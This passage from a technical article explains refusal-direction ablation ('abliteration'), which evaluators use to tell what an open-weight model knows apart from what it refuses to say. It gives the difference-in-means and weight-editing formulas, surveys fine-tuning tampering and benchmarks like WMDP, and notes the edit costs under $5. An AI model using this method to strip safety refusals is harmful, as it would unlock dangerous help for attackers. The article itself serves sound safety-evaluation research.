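# Refusal-direction ablation as a test of what a language model knows apart from what it is willing to say

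## Why a refusal hides what a model knows

Refusal-direction ablation edits a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, so that it answers questions it used to refuse. Evaluators use the edited model to find out what the original knows. They need such a method because developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal contains no answer to grade. A model that scores zero on a set of dangerous questions may be unwilling to answer them, may not know the answers, or both.

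In this field, a model's "willingness" means whether it attempts a task, and its "knowledge" means what it can state or do correctly when it tries. Neither word implies anything about intentions or an inner life.

OpenAI ran into this ambiguity in 2025 while preparing to release gpt-oss, a model anyone could download. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested it on long-form questions about biological threats, on which human experts score roughly 20%. The version meant for release scored 0.0 because it refused to answer. The researchers then trained the model further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests and for solving biology problems with a web browser, and its score passed the experts'. They attributed the gains partly to the loss of refusals and partly to added skill in biology. The first score was therefore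 useless as a measure of what gpt-oss knew before the extra training, and the final score was probably too high.

### Four combinations of willingness and knowledge

Suppose a bookseller's chatbot has a rule against giving away the endings of detective novels, and a customer asks it who the murderer is. The rule determines whether the chatbot answers, but whether an answer would be right depends on what the chatbot learned about the novel in training.

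| | The model knows the ending | The model does not know the ending |
|---|---|---|
| **Willing** (rule switched off) | It names the murderer. | It names the wrong character. |
| **Unwilling** (rule in force) | It declines to spoil the book. | It declines to spoil the book. |

If a rule makes a chatbot refuse to reveal a book's plot, a customer who gets the refusal cannot tell whether the chatbot could recite the plot or its training data never included the book. Asking again will not help. If the rule were switched off, one question would show which is true.

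A model may refuse a question whether or not it could answer it, so a refusal may not be a sign of knowledge. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, using both open and multiple-choice versions of the questions. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B got each open question ten times, and the questions were then sorted by how often it refused them. When it was given four options and told to pick a letter, it almost never refused. It picked the right letter about as often for questions it had mostly refused as for questions it had never refused, so its refusal rate on a question was almost no guide to whether it had the answer.

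Evaluators also have to decide how to score refusals, and the choice can reverse a ranking. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, examined two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. For some tests it counted every refusal as zero, and it also gave "refusal-corrected" scores that leave refusals out. On its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory work with pathogens of high concern, the later GPT-5.5 version scored 64.7% and refused almost nothing. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the test but scored higher on the few questions it answered. Counting its refusals as zero would badly understate what it knew. Leaving them out is not obviously better, since the questions it answered may well have been the easier ones.

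A model can also refuse and still answer in part. In several protein-design tasks, the GPT-5.5 version opened with a refusal but then supplied part of the solution, so its accuracy was higher than the share of runs without a refusal. For reasons like these, *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures knowledge, resistance to pressure and the harmfulness of answers separately. Among the twelve commercial models it tested, models with comparable knowledge differed markedly in how well their safeguards held.

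### Safeguards that act on willingness, and safeguards meant to act on knowledge

A safeguard is anything a developer does to stop a model from giving dangerous help, and refusal training is one example. After the model has learned from a large amount of text, the developer trains it further on dangerous requests and rewards it for declining them. This training targets the model's willingness to answer and isn't designed to remove the facts it has learned.

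Unlearning is further training intended to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, built one such method. Its training objective pushes the model's internal processing of hazardous text towards that of a novice in the subject, while keeping its processing of ordinary text the same. The resulting model does badly on hazardous questions, but this does not prove that the knowledge is gone. Li and colleagues themselves raised the possibility that an unlearned model might retain the knowledge and merely refuse to answer.

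Filtering happens before training, when the developer removes documents on the unwanted subject from the data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* for biology that could help in making weapons. A keyword list first picked out documents with at least two suspect terms. In one version of the filter, a small classifier then checked those documents and put the harmless ones back in the training data. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing that went into training the model. The filtered models still answered well when the question came with a passage containing the answer, and no choice of keywords can prevent that.

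### Open weights and tampering

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training sets and that determine how the model turns input into output. A closed model's weights stay with its developer. According to CTC at West Point, a terrorism research centre, the developer can update, restrict or withdraw the model and see who is using it and for what. An open-weight model is a file that anyone can download and, with enough computing power, run and alter, and nobody can recall it.

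*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies often surround a closed model with filters that screen questions and answers, but a user who holds the weights can leave the filters out. A company also can't undo mistakes in a model once it has released the weights. When outside testers found that an update of GPT-4o flattered its users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss, whose larger version had over three million downloads a month.

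Users can also tamper with a model, which means changing its weights or internal activations to defeat a safeguard. The best-studied form of tampering is fine-tuning, which is further training on examples the attacker chooses; ablation is another. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine tampering attacks on 21 open-weight models. For every model, at least one attack made it far more compliant with harmful requests while lowering its score on a general test by no more than a tenth.

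Once a model's weights are public, it matters a great deal whether a safeguard has hidden an ability or prevented it. If the model merely refuses, an attacker only has to remove the refusal. If the knowledge is absent, the attacker has to supply it, which takes suitable text, more training and enough understanding of the subject to choose the text. According to Casper and colleagues, adversarial fine-tuning has undone refusal training and unlearning within dozens of steps (small adjustments of the weights), and even the most resistant methods have lasted only several hundred steps in outside tests. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models showed substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps, on some 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of biology text. Those attacks took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, however, so a determined attacker could continue for longer.

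How much harm a hidden ability could do depends on how capable open-weight models are, and they are not far behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months in hacking skills, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

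### How evaluators test for dangerous knowledge

Much of the public research relies on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a four-option multiple-choice test that Li and colleagues published with their unlearning method. Specialists wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The first version had 4,157 questions. The current set has 3,668, with 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity.

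WMDP measures dangerous knowledge by proxy. Its questions cover knowledge that precedes, is related to or forms part of dangerous knowledge, because publishing dangerous questions would help attackers. To check the proxy, Li and colleagues kept private 122 biology questions that contained sensitive information. Two models did about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. A low score on WMDP therefore suggests that a model lacks what a malicious user would need. A high score is weaker evidence that the model could help such a user, since it may still be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps.

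A model can also score above chance on multiple-choice questions without knowing the answers. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions, compared with 25% for blind guessing. They therefore made a subset of 868 questions that excludes those three other models could get right from the options alone. A low score can mislead as well. *TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) defines safety as one minus accuracy on the biology questions, so a model can count as safer because it has lost general capability. One specially defended version of Llama 3 scored 0.917 for safety over the course of an attack but 0.144 for general capability. Dahlgren and Muhamed multiply the two scores at each point of the attack, so that a model with little remaining capability gets a low result.

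Open-ended questions are closer to what a real user would ask and leave less room for guessing, but somebody has to mark the answers. Evaluators usually write a rubric, which lists the points a good answer must contain and sometimes the errors it must avoid. A second language model, known as a judge, then applies the rubric to each answer. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI wrote rubrics with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific for the biological threat questions that gpt-oss refused, then adjusted both rubric and judge after comparing the marks with those of a biosecurity expert. Judges need such checks because their marks can differ from those of experts. The judge that Jin and colleagues used gave marks 18 to 24 points higher than three human experts did on a 100-point scale, although it put the answers in broadly the same order.

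Outsiders can seldom repeat this marking, because evaluators rarely publish the answer keys. A complete key to questions about making a weapon would partly explain how to make one. Published questions can also end up in training data, which spoils the test. Wallace and colleagues, for example, used WMDP's biology and chemistry questions to train the most dangerous version of gpt-oss they could. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* lists several of its biology tests as non-public, and according to *BioTIER* (2026), most leading AI firms now run proprietary biosecurity evaluations. Jin and colleagues do share their score tables, but they control access to the hazardous prompts and answers. *BioDisclose* (2026) offers sanitised records that let others redo the statistics without seeing operational details. Usually, though, readers of published results must either trust the marking or rely on a proxy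 such as WMDP.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

Whether we can change a model's willingness to answer without changing what it knows depends on how the model processes text. The model splits the text into tokens and represents each one as a long list of numbers. It passes these lists through a series of layers, which are stages of calculation with their own weights. Each layer uses the lists to compute a correction for each token, then adds it to that token's list. The running total for each token across the layers is called the residual stream, and its values at one token and one layer are called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final token into probabilities for the next token. The activations change with each question, while the weights stay the same.

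Epifantsev and colleagues write $h_t^{(\ell)}(x)$ for the activation at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$ when the input is $x$. It is a vector of $d$ numbers, or an arrow in $d$-dimensional space, where $d$ is in the thousands for most current models. A direction in that space is a fixed set of proportions among the numbers. An activation can extend more or less along one direction while also extending along others, much as a walk can take someone both north and east.

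Because every layer adds to the same total, researchers can track how a reply forms. Epifantsev and colleagues used a tool that converts an activation from an intermediate layer into a prediction of the next token. When they gave Llama-3.1-8B hazardous open questions, the probability of a word that begins a refusal rose gradually from about layer 11, and it rose higher for questions the model usually refused. When the questions were multiple-choice, the probability of the correct letter rose sharply between layers 15 and 18, while the probability of a refusal word stayed near zero. This evidence suggests that finding the answer and refusing to give it are partly separate processes.

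If a model's knowledge and its willingness to answer are separate enough, an evaluator can remove the refusal and ask the same questions again. The modified model is a willingness-only control, meant to differ from the original only in its willingness to answer. A right answer from the control would show that the original had the knowledge but refused to give it, while a wrong answer would suggest that the knowledge was missing.

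## How the refusal direction is found and removed

The method for making a willingness-only control comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). In each of 13 chat models, the researchers found a single direction in the activations that controlled refusal. Removing it made the models answer harmful requests they had refused before, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests.

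The team first tried to find the individual parts of a model that produce a refusal. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), the blog post that introduced the method, reports that this search gave only a rough outline, so they looked for a direction instead. The version that changes a model's weights soon became popular as "abliteration". *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (2026) credits the word to a developer known as FailSpy, who combined "ablation" and "obliteration". A supervisor of the original project later counted about 5,000 models with "abliterated" in their names on the model-sharing website Hugging Face.

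### Finding the direction

The method starts with two sets of instructions. Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful ones from public collections of requests that a chat model ought to refuse. They took another 128 from a collection of everyday requests called Alpaca, which includes questions such as how much sleep a person needs. They ran every instruction through the model and recorded the activations just after the end of the instruction, when the model has processed the whole request but has not begun its reply. Then they averaged the activations for each set and subtracted one average from the other:

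$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

Averaging smooths out what varies between requests and keeps what the requests in a set have in common. Subtracting one set's average from the other's gives the difference in means, $r$, whose length is the distance between the two averages. The researchers then divide $r$ by its length to get $\hat r$, a vector of length one that keeps only the direction.

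If activations had three numbers instead of thousands, the harmful average might be (4, 1, 2) and the harmless average (1, 1, −2). Their difference is $r$ = (3, 0, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives $\hat r$ = (0.6, 0, 0.8). The second number in $\hat r$ is 0 because it is the same in both averages.

The research group EleutherAI gave a theoretical reason for this choice in 2023. The simplest detector for a concept multiplies each number in an activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Neutralising the difference-in-means direction is both necessary and sufficient to hide a two-way distinction, such as harmful against harmless, from every detector of this kind. The choice also tolerates imperfect labels. If a detector does better on the researchers' labels than a constant guess, its weights must point at least partly along $r$. Adding $r$ will therefore still push the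 model's representation of harm the right way, even if it differs somewhat from the researchers' notion. The guarantee covers only simple detectors, and a model could encode the same distinction in a more complicated form.

The subtraction produces one candidate direction for each layer and token position, and most are of little use. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. They wanted a direction whose removal stopped refusals but hardly changed the model's predictions on harmless requests, and whose addition caused refusals. They also ruled out the last layers, where a direction might merely block the words "I'm sorry". As a check, they asked an ablated version of Meta's Llama-3 8B to repeat a typical refusal sentence. It did so word for word, so the edit must have acted on something earlier than the choice of words.

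### Removing the direction from the activations

Directional ablation sets to zero the part of an activation $x$ that lies along $\hat r$:

$$x' = x - \hat r(\hat r^{\top}x)$$

The term $\hat r^{\top}x$ is a single number, the sum of the products of the matching entries in $\hat r$ and $x$. It measures how far $x$ extends along the direction, and multiplying $\hat r$ by it gives the part to subtract.

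For example, if $\hat r$ is (0.6, 0, 0.8) and the activation is (5, 2, 0), the activation's component along $\hat r$ is 0.6 × 5 + 0 × 2 + 0.8 × 0 = 3. Subtracting 3 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (1.8, 0, 2.4) leaves (3.2, 2, −2.4), whose component along $\hat r$ is 1.92 − 1.92 = 0. Arditi and colleagues repeat this calculation at every layer and for every token, so that the residual stream carries no component along $\hat r$ into later layers.

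The same formula applies to harmless requests. In the example, the harmless average (1, 1, −2) has a distance of −1 along $\hat r$, and ablation moves it to (1.6, 1, −1.2). The harmful average (4, 1, 2) has a distance of 4 and moves to the same point, which differs from both original averages. The model therefore processes harmless requests with activations slightly different from those it had in training.

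Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, object that setting the component to zero makes sense if zero means "no refusal", but typical activations are often far from zero even when a model is answering normally. They instead subtract the component along $\hat r$ and add back the component of the average harmless activation. In the example, both averages would end up at (1, 1, −2), where the harmless average started. On one model with an unusual recurrent design, plain ablation produced nonsense, while the corrected version produced fluent text.

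A cruder approach is to subtract the whole of $r$ from every activation. Arditi and colleagues found that this stopped refusals about as well as ablation but disturbed ordinary behaviour more. In the three-number example, subtraction would move the harmless average by 5 units, to (−2, 1, −6), whereas ablation moves it by 1. They measured the disturbance by how badly each edited model predicted harmless answers that the original model had written. For Llama-3 8B, this error, called the loss, was 0.195 before any edit, 0.213 after ablation and 0.441 after subtraction.

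### Building the removal into the weights

Ablating activations means intervening every time the model runs. The alternative is to change the weights once and save the result as a new model. A layer contains a grid of weights, $W$, that converts the layer's internal result $t$ into the correction $Wt$, which the layer adds to the residual stream. The edit removes from $W$ whatever would produce output along $\hat r$:

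$$W' = W - \hat r\hat r^{\top}W$$

Arditi and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same effect. Suppose that the activation before a layer's correction, $x_{\text{pre}}$, has nothing along $\hat r$. The layer adds $Wt$, and ablation then removes the component along $\hat r$ from the total:

$$x' = (x_{\text{pre}} + Wt) - \hat r\hat r^{\top}(x_{\text{pre}} + Wt) = x_{\text{pre}} + (W - \hat r\hat r^{\top}W)t = x_{\text{pre}} + W't$$

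The middle step works because $\hat r^{\top}x_{\text{pre}}$ is zero. The researchers edit every weight matrix that adds to the residual stream, starting with the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into the first activations. As a result, no component along $\hat r$ enters the stream, and none has to be removed later.

In this example, ablating the activation and editing the weights give the same result. Suppose the next layer adds (2, 0, 1) to the ablated activation (3.2, 2, −2.4). If we ablate after the addition, the total (5.2, 2, −1.4) has a component of 2 along $\hat r$ and becomes (4, 2, −3). If we edit the weights, the layer adds (0.8, 0, −0.6) instead, and the total is again (4, 2, −3).

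*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) treats the two versions as interchangeable, but the proof assumes that each correction goes straight into the residual stream. In some newer designs, the model first normalises the correction by rescaling it and multiplying each of its numbers by a separate factor. If those factors were 2, 1 and 1, the edited correction (0.8, 0, −0.6) would become (1.6, 0, −0.6), ignoring the overall rescaling, and would again have a component of 0.48 along $\hat r$. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, identifies this problem in Gemma 2, Gemma 4, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1. According to *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026), the developer of one edited Gemma 2 model found in practice that editing the weights did not give the same results as intervening on the activations. An evaluator who downloads an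 "abliterated" version of such a model may therefore get a weaker edit than the formula suggests.

### Switching refusal off and on

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models' developers had used two different types of safety training, so the result did not depend on one company's method. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers warned that the finding might not hold for larger or later ones.

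The first test used 100 harmful instructions from a public set called JailbreakBench. The researchers counted each reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I cannot", and used a separate model, Llama Guard 2, to classify its content as safe or unsafe. The original models refused nearly everything, and ablation sharply reduced refusals. Llama-3 8B refused 95% of the instructions before ablation and 1% after, while the share of its replies classified as safe fell from 97% to 15%.

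Some replies contained neither a refusal nor anything harmful. When asked for proof that the Earth is flat, the ablated Llama-3 70B explained that it is round. When asked how to make a bomb, the ablated Gemma 7B gave a confident recipe with roughly the ingredients of a bath bomb. Gemma was willing to answer but did not answer correctly, and a test that only counted refusals would have missed this. An ablated Qwen 72B did the opposite, opening with a stock refusal and then outlining what the user had asked for.

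In the second test, the researchers added $r$ to the activations while the models processed 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse these too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Disruption to the model might explain why removing a direction stops refusals, but it is a much less plausible explanation for why adding the same direction produces fluent refusals.

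The ablated model's descriptions of its own behaviour are a poor guide to what it will answer. Arditi and colleagues gave the ablated Llama-3 8B a list of five requests and asked which it should reject. It picked the same three as the original model, though its reasons were muddled. An evaluator therefore has to ask the model the actual questions and count the refusals.

### The effect of the system prompt

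The researchers also compared ablation with other ways of defeating refusals, using 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test. HarmBench normally includes each model's default system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The table gives the percentage of requests for which a classifier judged that the model did what was asked.

| Model | Original, with system prompt | Ablated, with system prompt | Ablated, without system prompt |
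|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

The system prompt made a large difference for the Llama-2 models. Llama-2's prompt instructs the model to avoid harmful, unethical or dangerous content, while Qwen's only describes the model as a helpful assistant. The wording alone does not seem to explain the effect, because compliance hardly fell, to 75.5% and 78.0%, when the researchers gave Llama-2's prompt to the ablated Qwen 7B and 14B. They then tried 12 different system prompts on the two 7B models. Qwen's compliance averaged 76.7%, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points, while Llama-2's averaged 30.0%, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points. Llama-2 seems more responsive to system prompts in general, though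 the researchers did not establish why.

An ablated model can evidently still follow a written instruction to be careful. If an evaluator leaves such an instruction in the system prompt, the model may withhold answers it could have given, and its score would then understate what it knows. Anyone with the weights can delete the system prompt, so scores without it also show more realistically what an attacker would get.

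### Scores on ordinary tests

An ablated model that answers everything is useless as a control if the edit has also damaged its knowledge. To check for this, Arditi and colleagues ran the original and ablated versions of all 13 models on several public tests. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, ARC covers school science, and GSM8K has arithmetic word problems. TruthfulQA has questions for which a popular answer is false. Each entry below gives the ablated model's score, followed by the change from the original in percentage points.

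| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | 43.0 (−0.1) | 37.6 (−1.1) | 29.7 (−0.3) | 37.1 (−4.6) |
| Qwen 7B | 54.8 (−2.0) | 52.0 (+0.3) | 41.8 (−6.3) | 47.9 (−3.7) |
| Qwen 14B | 66.1 (+0.2) | 60.3 (−1.0) | 59.3 (−1.0) | 50.4 (−2.5) |
| Qwen 72B | 76.5 (−0.7) | 67.2 (−0.4) | 76.3 (+0.8) | 55.0 (−1.4) |
| Yi 6B | 62.6 (−0.6) | 56.6 (−0.8) | 39.0 (−1.6) | 44.2 (−5.9) |
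| Yi 34B | 73.5 (−1.4) | 65.6 (+0.7) | 65.5 (+0.5) | 51.9 (−3.5) |
| Gemma 2B | 36.8 (−0.1) | 43.0 (−0.3) | 10.8 (−0.3) | 40.4 (−5.4) |
| Gemma 7B | 51.8 (+0.1) | 51.7 (+0.2) | 31.3 (−0.7) | 44.7 (−2.4) |
| Llama-2 7B | 46.8 (−0.7) | 53.0 (−0.7) | 22.7 (−0.4) | 41.6 (−3.7) |
| Llama-2 13B | 53.6 (0.0) | 60.4 (+0.1) | 35.3 (−0.3) | 42.6 (−1.4) |
| Llama-2 70B | 63.1 (+0.1) | 65.2 (−0.2) | 54.5 (+1.5) | 51.8 (−1.0) |
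| Llama-3 8B | 65.0 (−0.8) | 62.3 (−0.1) | 74.3 (−1.6) | 48.3 (−3.4) |
| Llama-3 70B | 79.8 (−0.1) | 71.5 (−0.3) | 90.8 (−0.4) | 59.5 (−2.3) |

On MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, most of the changes are too small to distinguish from chance. MMLU scores fell by about half a point on average. The main exception is Qwen 7B, which lost 6.3 points on GSM8K, more than an eighth of its original score. Yi 34B also had a statistically significant drop on MMLU. Only one of the 13 models clearly got worse at arithmetic, but an evaluator usually studies one model at a time and can't assume that the one they are studying avoided such a loss.

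TruthfulQA scores fell for every model, by 3.2 points on average. Arditi and colleagues point out that the benchmark's questions touch on conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss. They asked Llama-3 8B, for example, why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original model replied that there is no conclusive evidence that UFOs are alien ships. The ablated model called it "the eternal question" and suggested motives for a cover-up. The original model had not refused this question, so the edit affected the content of answers as well as refusals.

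This pattern complicates tests of dangerous knowledge. Ordinary tests show that a model's general knowledge mostly survives ablation, but questions about pathogens or hacking are closer to the topics models refuse to discuss than school science is. The 2024 results don't directly measure knowledge of those topics, and later studies have found larger losses in some models.

### Why ablation teaches the model no answers

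Other methods can remove refusals just as thoroughly, but ablation has an advantage as a control because it needs harmful requests but no harmful answers. The activations used to compute $r$ come from just before the model replies. When researchers choose among the candidate directions, they check whether the model refuses and whether its behaviour on harmless requests has changed, but never whether it answers a harmful request correctly. The weight edit then only removes the chosen direction. No step gives the model a fact about biology, chemistry or hacking that it did not already have.

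Arditi and colleagues also tried fine-tuning Llama-3 8B to stop it refusing. They had another chat model, Mistral 7B, write replies to harmful instructions, and kept 243 that were both compliant and harmful. About ten minutes of training on these replies reduced refusals to zero, compared with 1% after ablation. The fine-tuned model also became better at predicting the ordinary answers in Alpaca, where its loss fell from 1.912 to 1.626, while ablation left the loss almost unchanged at 1.944. The researchers suspect that this happened because Mistral's replies resembled the Alpaca answers, which would mean that the model learned something from the examples besides willingness to comply.

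When a fine-tuned model gives a correct answer in a test of dangerous knowledge, the evaluator has to work out whether the model already knew it or learned it from the training examples. OpenAI's extra training of gpt-oss had this problem. With an ablated model, a correct answer must come from what the model had already learned, from the wording of the question or from a lucky guess. *Willing but Unable* (Carleo, Liguori and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about models that write code, that removing refusal unlocks an ability the model already has but does not create one that is missing.

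Ablation is also cheap. Arditi and colleagues estimate that editing a model with 70 billion parameters costs less than $5 in computing. Evaluators can therefore make a control for almost any open-weight model, and people who want the dangerous answers can make the same edit.

### What the direction might represent

The "refusal direction" is named for what happens when researchers remove or add it. Arditi and colleagues caution that it may instead represent "harm" or "danger", or have no straightforward meaning. One of their experiments, on the base versions of four chat models before any chat or safety training, adds to this concern. Base models do not refuse harmful requests by default, but their activations aligned strongly with the chat model's refusal direction on harmful instructions and only weakly on harmless ones. The direction therefore existed before the model learned to refuse,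 and safety training apparently repurposed it.

Later work suggests that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, though the two are related. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) extracted a direction for each. On a version of Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94% of harmless instructions, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. Because both directions caused refusals, the researchers designed another task to tell them apart. In that task, the two directions pushed the model's answers in opposite ways.

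The choice of instructions also affects the direction. Requests about weapons and fraud differ from requests about sleep and college in subject as well as harmfulness, and the difference in means reflects both. *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines* tried to cancel the difference in subject by pairing harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics. According to Young, this gave no direction that worked. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the usual direction is about refusal and how much is about the topics that tend to provoke it. There may also be more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes several that share a large component, and some later methods remove more than one.

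Ablation may remove information that the model needs to answer correctly. For example, if the refusal direction also helps the model represent danger, the ablated model might wrongly identify which of two laboratory procedures carries the greater risk of infection. The evaluator would then record the knowledge as missing even though the original model had it.

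## What the comparison is meant to prove, and on what assumptions

To use an ablated model as a control, an evaluator gives it the same questions as the original model and compares the scores. Let the compliance rate, $c$, be the share of questions that a model attempts, and let the conditional accuracy, $a$, be the share of those attempts that are correct. The model's score over all the questions is the product of the two:

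$$S = c \times a$$

The original model scores $S_0 = c_0a_0$ and the ablated model scores $S_1 = c_1a_1$, where $c$ is the share of questions a model attempts and $a$ is its accuracy on those attempts. If ablation changes only willingness to answer and removes nearly all refusals, $c_1$ is close to 1, and $S_1$ is close to the share of questions the original model could have answered correctly. Evaluators therefore treat the increase, $S_1 - S_0$, as ability that refusal had hidden, and the ablated model's error rate on the questions it attempts, $1 - a_1$, as missing knowledge.

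Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, used the same two quantities to study jailbreaks, which are techniques, usually specially worded prompts, that get a model to answer questions it would otherwise refuse. They measured how well ordinary models answered biology and mathematics questions, trained or instructed the models to refuse those subjects, and then used jailbreaks to get answers again. Because they had scores from before the refusals, they could tell how much each jailbreak reduced accuracy. The evaluator of a released model rarely has such a score because developers usually publish only the version that refuses, so the ablated model serves as a substitute for the unpublished version.

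### Five assumptions

The inference depends on five assumptions, and the error points in a different direction depending on which one fails.

| Assumption | How it can fail | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal is gone. | The ablated model still refuses some questions. | $S_1$ is too low, so the evaluator underestimates the hidden ability. |
| Knowledge and reasoning are intact. | The edit makes the model fail questions it could have answered correctly. | $a_1$ and $S_1$ are too low, so the evaluator underestimates the hidden ability and overestimates the missing knowledge. |
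| The edit taught the model nothing. | Extra training or hints supply some of the answers. | $a_1$ and $S_1$ are too high, so the evaluator overestimates the hidden ability. |
| $a_0$ and $a_1$ cover comparable questions. | The original attempted mostly easy questions, and the ablated model also attempts hard ones. | $a_1$ is lower than $a_0$ without any loss of knowledge, and the evaluator mistakes the difference for damage. If the refused questions were the easier ones, real damage may go unnoticed. |
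| Grading separates correctness from compliance. | The judge gives credit for fluent, compliant answers that are wrong. | $a_1$ and $S_1$ are too high, so the evaluator overestimates the hidden ability. |

Evaluators can check an ablated model for leftover refusals and obvious damage before asking it any dangerous questions. Carleo and colleagues accepted an ablated code-writing model only if it refused at most 5% of a separate set of harmful prompts, predicted harmless text nearly as well as the original, and wrote valid, plausible code. If a model failed any of these checks, they made a new one. Without the checks, a low score could have reflected either the limit of the model's ability or damage from the edit. Checking actual code matters because Young found that capping how far each edit could change the model's predictions for the first token of a reply did not limit the loss of capability.

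Plain ablation teaches the model no answers, but the evaluator can still inflate the score when choosing which edited model to use. An evaluator who makes a hundred versions and keeps the one that scores best on the dangerous questions is selecting partly for luck. Young avoided a similar problem when measuring refusals. The software tried 100 edits of each model and chose one by its refusals on one set of prompts, and Young then counted refusals on 972 other prompts.

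Graders need to check whether each answer is correct and, when the model declines, why. The ablated Gemma model that gave Arditi and colleagues a recipe for a bath bomb complied, but its answer was not correct. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three reasons a model may decline: the question is ambiguous, the model lacks the knowledge, or an answer could do harm. A reply of "I don't know" is some evidence of missing knowledge, while a refusal on safety grounds is not. Ablation may suppress both kinds of reply. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* built one direction from 11 categories of refusal, some of them about the limits of the model's abilities, and removing it reduced refusals across the categories. An ablated model may therefore guess where the original would have said it didn't know. Wrong guesses lower $a_1$ but leave $S_1$ unchanged.

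Some replies are neither answers nor refusals. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) record provider-flagged refusals separately from output that their software cannot interpret. An evaluator who counted garbled output as refusal would conclude that the ablated model was still unwilling to answer, when in fact the edit had damaged it.

### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator gives both models the same 200 questions on a hazardous subject.

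| | Original model | Ablated model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions attempted | 40 | 190 |
| Correct answers | 28 | 114 |
| Compliance rate, $c$ | 20% | 95% |
| Conditional accuracy, $a$ | 70% | 60% |
| Score, $S$ | 14% | 57% |

The score rises by 43 percentage points, or 86 questions, and the evaluator would attribute this to hidden ability. The ablated model gets 76 of its 190 attempts wrong, so the evaluator would estimate the missing knowledge at 40%.

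Conditional accuracy fell from 70% to 60%, but both models could have the same knowledge if the original was more likely to refuse questions it would have got wrong. Suppose the ablated model gives the same answers as the original to the 40 questions that the original attempted, and so gets 28 of them right. Its other 86 correct answers must then come from the 150 questions that only the ablated model attempted, an accuracy of 57% on those questions.

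The evaluator can check whether the edit damaged the model by comparing the two models on the 40 questions that both attempted. If the ablated model gets 28 right too, the comparison shows no sign of damage. If it gets only 20, the edit has probably done some harm. However, the edit may do more damage on the other 150 questions, which did trigger a refusal.

The ablated model also refused 10 questions, and nobody knows how it would have answered them. Its score without refusals would be between 114 out of 200 (57%), if it got all 10 wrong, and 124 out of 200 (62%), if it got all 10 right. This range requires no assumption about why the model refused. The same calculation for the original model, which refused 160 questions, gives a range from 14% to 94%. Ablation therefore narrows the range from 80 percentage points to 5.

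The range from 57% to 62% covers only the uncertainty about refusals. A different set of 200 questions on the same subject could easily have moved the score 7 points either way. If the questions were multiple-choice with four options, some correct answers would also be guesses. A model that knew the answers to 47% of the questions it attempted and guessed blindly at the rest would be right about 60% of the time.

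### Counting refusals as zero or leaving them out

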